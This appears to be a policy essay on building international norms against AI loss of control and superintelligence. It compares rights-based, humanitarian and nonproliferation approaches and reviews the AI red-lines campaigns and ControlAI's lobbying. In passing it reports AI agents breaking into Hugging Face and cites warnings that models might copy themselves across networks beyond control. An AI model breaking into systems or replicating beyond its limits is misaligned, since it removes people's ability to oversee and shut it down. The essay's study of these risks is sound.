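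Türk spoke of "generations of humanity to come", which raises the harder question of whether people who don't exist yet have rights. Campaigners can mostly avoid it, because nearly everyone who would die in a catastrophe ten years from now is alive today. But some philosophers think the worst thing about extinction is that it would prevent all later generations from existing. A right to life doesn't cover that loss, since few people believe that anyone has a right to be brought into existence.

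The countries that matter most are also hard to influence through human rights. China signed the covenant but never ratified it. The United States ratified it but doesn't accept that its duties extend to people abroad. According to Farge, the United States opposed Türk's second term, and the Trump administration had stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council the year before.

### From deterrence to consequences

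Humanitarian norms limit what armies may do to people, even in a just war. A treaty added to the Geneva Conventions forbids indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. For decades these rules had little effect on nuclear weapons, because governments discussed them mainly in terms of deterrence, or whether the threat to use them prevented war. Experts from the nuclear powers dominated that debate, which left diplomats from countries such as Costa Rica and Samoa with little to add.

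The humanitarian initiative focused instead on what would happen if someone used a nuclear weapon. In 2010 the members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use. Norway, Mexico and Austria then held three conferences in 2013 and 2014, where doctors, relief workers and survivors described what a nuclear explosion does to a city. Participants at the first concluded that no government or aid organisation could adequately help the victims of even one explosion in a populated area.

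That conclusion was useful because people could accept it without settling whether deterrence works. It also gave every country a reason to take part, since refugees and smoke cross borders. Austria invited other states to pledge to close the legal gap, and in July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with only the Netherlands voting against. Its members promise never to develop, possess, use or threaten to use the weapons.

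No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and none took part in the negotiations. Norway hosted the first conference but stayed out too, because it belongs to NATO, whose members rely on American nuclear weapons. Supporters say the treaty still stigmatises the weapons and has led some banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make them. But the nuclear powers have been modernising their arsenals since 2017, and some have been expanding them.

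There is some precedent for a ban that affects states outside it. *Authority in the Breach* examines whether the landmine treaty changed the policies of states that refused to join. The United States, for example, has barely used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. But in 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. A norm can weaken when states that accept it feel threatened, even after it has passed its tipping point.

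AI campaigners could use the same approach. A health ministry can ask how long its hospitals would cope if AI agents disabled the power grid and the telephone network, or who would have the authority to shut the agents down, without having an opinion on superintelligence. A spokesperson for Türk's office likewise described the danger as disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. These harms are far milder than extinction, but officials know what a long power cut does, so they can plan for one without agreeing on how likely it is.

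The humanitarian remedy would be a complete ban, backed by stigma and open to any country that wants to join. The Red Cross and the coalitions that campaigned against mines and nuclear weapons know how to promote such a ban. But AI is harder to stigmatise than nuclear weapons, which are useful only as weapons and which few voters would miss. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and the ban would target a more capable version of something people like. It also wouldn't bind the United States or China unless they joined.

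### The treaties that keep weapons from spreading

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, is based on a different bargain. States with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on. The others promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Under Article VI, all members must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

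Treating AI limits as a nonproliferation problem brings in inspectors, export controls and security ministries, which have more power than human rights offices. Nonproliferation also has an impressive record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s, and more than half a century after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty there are nine. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also gave up the idea of building nuclear weapons once the United States promised to defend them.

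The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes unequal obligations. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. India refused to join, partly because it considered this unfair, and later built its own bomb. If governments copied the arrangement for AI, American and Chinese companies could keep building the most capable systems while everyone else promised not to start. Other countries would resent this, and it would not stop one of the leading companies from losing control of its own system, so a rule against loss of control has to bind those companies first.

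Software is also much easier to copy than nuclear material. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. They can weigh what is in a store, and a country that gives some away has less left. An AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, would be a two-terabyte file. It would fit on a pocket-sized disk, and someone could send it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. Copying would leave the original in place, so an inspector who found the original could not conclude that there were no copies.

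AI could also spread without anyone smuggling it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* warns that future models might copy themselves to computer networks around the world, and argues that Anthropic has understated how hard such models would be to control.

Defenders of the nonproliferation analogy would inspect training instead of the model file. Companies need huge numbers of specialised chips and large amounts of electricity to train the most capable models, and both are difficult to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and compare a data centre's electricity use with the work it declares. Inspections would help most before a dangerous model exists. After that, people can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train, and as methods improve, other companies will need fewer chips to train a similar model.

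The Biological Weapons Convention is less unequal, because it forbids every member to have the weapons. But what it bans depends largely on purpose. Members may keep dangerous microbes in types and quantities they can justify for peaceful ends, such as developing vaccines. A similar test would work against someone who uses AI to make a weapon, but not against loss of control, because a company can lose control of a system it built for peaceful reasons.

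The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. The treaty is therefore evidence that rival powers can sign a ban, but not that they will obey it.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A red line is a specific AI behaviour or use that governments would prohibit outright. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree internationally on such lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, started it with The Future Society, another non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly's high-level meeting in September 2025, according to CeSIA (2025).

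The organisers cited the nuclear and biological treaties, both from the Cold War, as proof that rivals can cooperate. When a reader objected that the biological treaty was a poor example, they replied that its weaknesses were why they had mentioned verification and enforcement. They would like an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another reader pointed out that everyone could see real examples of nuclear, biological and chemical harm before governments agreed to those treaties. Attaching AI limits to an older norm can give a campaign some of that norm's authority, but it does not supply the examples of harm that the norm's founders had.

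The call doesn't endorse any particular red line, but the organisers gave examples and attached most of them to something that others had already accepted. The strength of these roots varies a great deal:

| Example of a red line | Earlier agreement the organisers point to | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system that helps make weapons of mass destruction | Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Binding treaties |
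| No AI control over launching nuclear weapons | An understanding between the United States and China | Two governments, but no treaty |
| No social scoring or mass surveillance | A recommendation adopted by UNESCO's 193 members | Almost every government, but not binding |
| No system that copies or significantly improves itself without explicit human authorisation | A consensus among senior Chinese and American scientists | No government |
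| No system that people can't immediately shut down | The Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil society document | No government |

The last two examples, the ones that deal with loss of control, have the weakest basis in existing norms. Governments have already promised not to build biological weapons, but they have made no such commitment to ensure that people can always switch off a computer program.

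The organisers also left out the word "extinction". They said it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing, and that policymakers found "losing meaningful human control" more concrete. This fits the surveys in which messages about extinction came last. Referring to control also makes grafting easier, because laws on cars, aircraft and medical devices already assume that someone is in control, whereas no government has a law on extinction.

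As CIVICUS describes the plan, states might endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and discuss them more widely at the UN dialogue in Geneva that July. By the end of the year, governments would start negotiating a binding treaty, through either a UN resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers. Even if the plan succeeded, the agreement would come after the deadline in the call.

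Governments came closest on 21 September, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). As foreign minister, Støre had led the diplomacy that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 22 leaders backed the statement, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and South Africa. They wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked UN members to consider creating an international body that would write standards, help check compliance and convene governments if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds.

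But the leaders didn't name anything that AI companies must never do or set any thresholds. They also did not directly propose slowing AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The statement is still progress towards an international body that could one day enforce red lines. With about a month left, governments are very unlikely to meet the campaign's deadline.

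The deadline may still have helped. It gave the organisers a reason to go back to governments within a year, and the summer's incidents gave them something new to talk about.

### The statement on self-improvement

On 24 September, three days after the leaders' statement, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect published a more specific demand. *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) until it can be done safely. The groups note that AI companies recognise the danger but set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that outsiders can verify.

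Their supporting demands are practical:

- An independent authority would make developers show that their most capable systems are safe, including systems that they use only inside the company.
- Auditors, and not the companies, would decide what to test, and could publish what they find.
- Companies would report serious incidents quickly and publicly, and governments would prepare an international response, including ways to shut systems down.
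- Governments would open negotiations on international thresholds and on a body able to verify them.

Unlike Adam's Law in California, the rule on internal use would have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The statement draws on both human rights and nonproliferation norms. It cites Türk's request that companies limit AI self-improvement and mentions systematic human rights violations, but the verification it proposes resembles nuclear inspections. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed, most of which work on AI. Despite the statement's human rights language, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross had not yet signed. The Mathias Habib Foundation, named after the Lebanese teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, did sign, so at least one group founded after a death now supports a demand about loss of control.

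The Future of Life Institute also signed, but has taken a more confrontational approach. Its policy director responded to the leaders' statement by demanding immediate limits in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). The institute then published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on 18 November. Naming one company makes the causal story clearer, although Anthropic's rivals are also working on self-improvement.

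### One demand, three rules

Consider the demand that no AI system may improve itself without human approval. Suppose that a company wants an AI system to spend three weeks designing, training and testing its successor. An engineer clicks "approve" on the first morning and looks at the result at the end. Campaigners would get a different rule from each body of norms:

| | Human rights | Humanitarian | Nonproliferation |
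|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A government must stop the project if it foreseeably endangers lives | Nobody may run such a project, with or without approval | Nobody may run it outside a licensed and inspected site |
| Who can approve it | A company, answerable to a regulator and the courts | Nobody | A government or an international body |
| What outsiders check | The company's risk assessment and safeguards | Whether anyone is doing it at all | Chips, electricity and training records |
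| What happens to a violator | Lawsuits, fines and criticism from the UN | Public shame and the loss of investors | Loss of the licence or of access to chips, and perhaps sanctions |
| Main weakness | People disagree about which dangers are foreseeable | The United States and China can stay out | The United States and China may exempt themselves |

The engineer's click of approval would satisfy the demand as written, but it probably shouldn't satisfy any of these rules. Under the human rights version, a regulator would ask whether the engineer understood the risk and could have stopped the work. Under the nonproliferation version, a company couldn't approve its own project. The humanitarian version removes the words "without human approval", because permission doesn't make a project acceptable if nobody could respond adequately to a failure. Campaigners who choose the humanitarian version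 would be asking for a much stricter rule than the one they started with.

All three also depend on a definition of self-improvement, and nobody has agreed on one. According to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added by May 2026 and led 26% of its internal research and development tasks by August. Under a strict definition, the demand would already forbid much of the company's ordinary work, but under a loose one it would forbid nothing, because people still supervise the projects. A reader of the Global Call raised the same problem in 2025 and suggested limiting what systems can do instead of how companies build them.

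Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank where she works, reports in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* that experts broadly agree on the danger but not on which signs should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. Nuclear inspection is easier in this respect because everyone agrees on what plutonium is.

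Nonproliferation offers the best model for enforcing this demand because it relies on inspections, and only outside inspectors could tell whether a company was keeping to the rule. Washington and Beijing are also most used to this approach, because the nuclear treaty lets both keep their weapons while forbidding them to others. Campaigners who copied the inspections without changing who is exempt could get a treaty that both governments like and that leaves their own companies free to continue. The human rights approach is weaker on inspection, but it doesn't exempt countries that developed the technology first. A campaign could argue that every government owes people protection from this danger, then propose inspections as the way to protect them. It would also have to define approval, for example as a decision by someone outside the company who has seen the test results and can refuse.

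## Winning over organisations and officials, and telling whether a norm is forming

A campaign doesn't need mass support if it can persuade the few hundred people who write and enforce the rules. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tried this approach since late 2024. Its staff meet lawmakers privately, explain the risk of extinction, and ask them to take a public position.

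### Briefing lawmakers

García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes the meetings she held as a ControlAI adviser up to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the politicians were in the House of Commons, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most knew little about AI beyond occasional use of ChatGPT. About one in three agreed to sign a statement, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

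Cold emails worked better than she expected, provided she kept following up. She found it wiser to open with the 2023 extinction statement than with her own claim that AI could kill everyone. She showed politicians the statement and let them read the signatories' names, including those of the people who run the AI companies. Listeners also easily followed comparisons with bridges and medicines, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them. Some listeners remained hard to convince. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and one politician assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous.

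The statement notes that scientists and company heads have warned of extinction, and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It asks the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, but doesn't ask for a prohibition.

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author report that by 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. Two debates in the House of Lords followed. With ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment that would let a minister order AI systems or data centres to be shut down in an emergency. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) also lists a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament, and says ControlAI did all this with fewer than 15 people.

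Andrea reports that about half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefs go on to support it. lgonza puts the figure at 48.5%, excluding politicians who signed by email or before the meeting began. If each of the 160 meetings was with a different politician, the briefings won over about 78 politicians, and about a third of the signatures came some other way.

These signatures are public, so they are good evidence that politicians from several parties will put their names to a warning about extinction. They are weaker evidence that the briefings changed minds, because politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email. AI also improved a great deal during those months, and some signatories might have become worried without a briefing. ControlAI could test the effect of its briefings by inviting a random half of the remaining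 MPs first, then comparing how often each half raised the subject in Parliament before inviting the rest.

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest and most efficient. Both authors belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, as they openly say. The ranking also depends on who counts. Only about 46 of the 125 signatories are MPs, whereas the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year with help from a sympathetic press. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask collected 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion and helped to bring about the Climate Change Act of 2008. But it did have a mass movement, since about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs.

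### One submission in 1,534

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French non-profit CeSIA, argues for much more work like ControlAI's. His most striking evidence is that only one of the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance mentions "takeover". He runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

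His team searched for exact strings of letters, so a submission that warned of machines "taking over" would not have counted. A reader then used an AI model to check the meaning of every submission and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar, including those from the African Union and a South Korean government institute. The author replied that losing control of an AI system need not mean extinction. He went through 64 of the submissions with another AI model and found that about nine, or 0.6% of all submissions, described extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

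The single mention of "takeover" therefore mostly reflects word choice. Nine and 108 are better estimates, although both are still low and depend on an AI model's reading. They cover submissions from governments and companies as well as charities. More than 200 submissions called for "red lines", so many participants want something forbidden even if few mention catastrophe.

Some organisations that fear a catastrophe avoid saying so. In one case the essay describes, around ten civil society groups made a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but the submission named no specific risk because the groups worried that officials would dismiss the whole letter over a risk they didn't believe in. CeSIA declined to sign the submission. The tactic may get an organisation a second meeting, but it gives officials the impression that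 hardly anyone outside the AI companies is worried.

### Why a gatekeeper might decline

The UN human rights office and the Red Cross have both warned about loss of control, but neither has taken up the cause of banning superintelligence. Such organisations could have good reasons not to.

Whether an organisation takes up an issue depends partly on its mandate. The Red Cross, for example, exists to protect people in war. Human Rights Watch could take up autonomous weapons before they had any known victims because it already worked on the laws of war.

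Evidence is another difficulty. Human Rights Watch built its reputation by interviewing victims and witnesses and checking their accounts. Its researchers can't check a forecast of an AI catastrophe that way. If it endorsed a prediction that turned out wrong, governments it accuses of torture would cite the mistake against it.

Present harms also compete with catastrophic AI risks for staff and money. Bliss interviewed 53 people for *Existential Advocacy*, a study of lawyers and other legal advocates who work on existential risk. One said that lawmakers often ask how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". A human rights organisation trying to free political prisoners could ask the same question. Bliss also notes the criticism that the movement draws attention away from current injustices, which would worry an organisation whose members joined to fight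 them.

A global organisation also has to consider its members outside rich countries. The CeSIA essay cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who found that people in international policy circles considered talk of very powerful AI slightly discrediting because they saw it as an American imperialist idea.

Any of these reasons could apply even if the organisation believes the danger is real, and several concern how much the campaign demands. The Red Cross or Human Rights Watch could more easily support independent testing or a duty to report incidents than a ban on a technology nobody has built. Carpenter's focus groups also stressed relations between organisations, so campaigners might do better to approach a gatekeeper through a partner it already trusts.

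### Can officials act without the public?

The CeSIA essay estimates that between 100 and 1,000 officials, advisers and journalists largely determine how seriously governments take AI risk, and that most of the top policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. If so, campaigners could reach them in a few years of meetings. Governments have acted without much public attention before, as when they banned blinding lasers in 1995.

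Officials may also accept higher costs if they come to see AI as a security problem. The Jakarta Post opinion article *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that this shift matters more than whether Britain bans superintelligence, because governments restrict security threats even when doing so hurts the economy. But seeing AI as a security problem might also make a defence ministry want to build superintelligence before other countries do.

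The main objection to relying on officials is that they can drop a commitment when the public isn't paying attention. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models. In early 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs". More than a year later, politicians were still signing ControlAI's request that the government keep its promise. Few voters had noticed the delay, and the industry had far better access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

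Another of lgonza's examples is less convincing as evidence of politicians abandoning a commitment. The Conservative Environment Network, a group of MPs, shrank from more than 130 members to 49 after the 2024 election because members lost their seats. The whole party had fallen to 121 MPs, so the network's share of them rose from about 37% to 40%. A cross-party list like ControlAI's is safer from that kind of loss, and about half of its Westminster signatories sit in the Lords and never face an election.

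Officials can probably adopt a cheap rule quietly, but a ban on superintelligence would be expensive, and ministers would have to defend it every time a company threatened to move abroad. The CeSIA essay concedes that political will also affects enforcement. Its author thinks the European Union might never impose meaningful penalties under its AI Act if the public doesn't care.

### Six signs

The three-stage model is too coarse to show whether a young campaign made progress this year. The table divides the early part of a norm's life into smaller steps, each with a sign that an outsider can check. The steps needn't happen in this order.

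| Step | Sign to look for | Ban on superintelligence, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is discussed | People outside the campaign raise it, including opponents | Yes |
| A gatekeeper adopts it | An established organisation gives it staff and money | Not yet |
| States repeat the language | A government calls for a prohibition | No: leaders call for human control |
| A text exists | A bill or treaty defines what is forbidden | Yes, but only as proposals |
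| Violators make excuses | A company pursuing superintelligence feels obliged to explain itself | Rarely |
| Someone bears a cost to comply | A company or country gives up something valuable because of the rule | No |

Politicians now talk about the issue regularly. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April that turned "toward the existential". In November, a Welsh MP prepared to lead the first House of Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). According to the CeSIA essay, 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as people, up from a handful in early 2023.

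The author adds that this number doubles about every five and a half months, but that can't be true of the whole period. At that rate, five members in early 2023 would have become more than 700 by mid-2026, and Congress has only 535. The author also counts only about three members who make some sacrifice to push for safety.

Governments now talk about keeping AI under human control. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public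 benefit. Read strictly, the first would forbid any system people couldn't control, but Burnham didn't say companies must stop building one. The wording of the compact will show whether he meant it strictly.

Burnham's government had already rejected an explicit ban on superintelligence. Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back it. The government said the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills of this kind rarely become law without the government's help.

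The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is more detailed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill also calls for international agreements, without which only American companies would have to stop.

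Critics have begun to argue with the bill's wording, which is a modest sign of progress. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. If so, the bill would prohibit products that millions of people use, and its sponsors would have to narrow it or defend the ban. Both versions were still in committee in late November. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump could veto it, and his administration has ruled out even mandatory licences for new models.

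Excuses, like those the United States has made about landmines in South Korea, would be better evidence of a norm than proposed laws. A company that says it has to build superintelligence before China does may be making such an excuse, but only if it agrees that building it would otherwise be wrong. For now, companies mostly treat superintelligence as something to be proud of, and Meta named a laboratory after it. By contrast, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI explained itself at length and promised better safeguards. So a norm against losing control of AI agents seems further along than one against building superintelligence.

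The sacrifices companies have made fit the same pattern. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model because its safeguards had failed, and it intends to continue once they improve. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has described raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques get better, while Sanders wants a permanent ban. García Martínez notes that some employees have given up shares worth millions of dollars to speak out, but these personal sacrifices do not bind their employers, as a ban would have to.

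### Signs that mislead

Signature counts are easy to misread when a campaign's demand differs from the statement people signed. On its homepage, ControlAI calls for a prohibition on superintelligence and says just below that more than 100 UK lawmakers support its campaign, but those lawmakers signed a statement about binding regulation. The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers is a better measure of support for a ban in Britain. ControlAI's Canadian statement does ask for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, so adding its signatures to those on the UK regulation statement would combine support for two different demands.

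Counts of meetings can mislead in the same way. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff" in the United States. By lgonza's count in May, only 18 were members of Congress.

People can also support regulating AI without supporting a ban. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws called the behaviour of AI agents a "warning shot". Their laws set rules for how companies manage the risks of advanced models, but a company could obey all three while trying to build superintelligence.

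Votes against data centres are even easier to misinterpret. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that roughly 45 measures on data centres appeared on American ballots in November, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly worried about local costs and nuisance, not about AI research.
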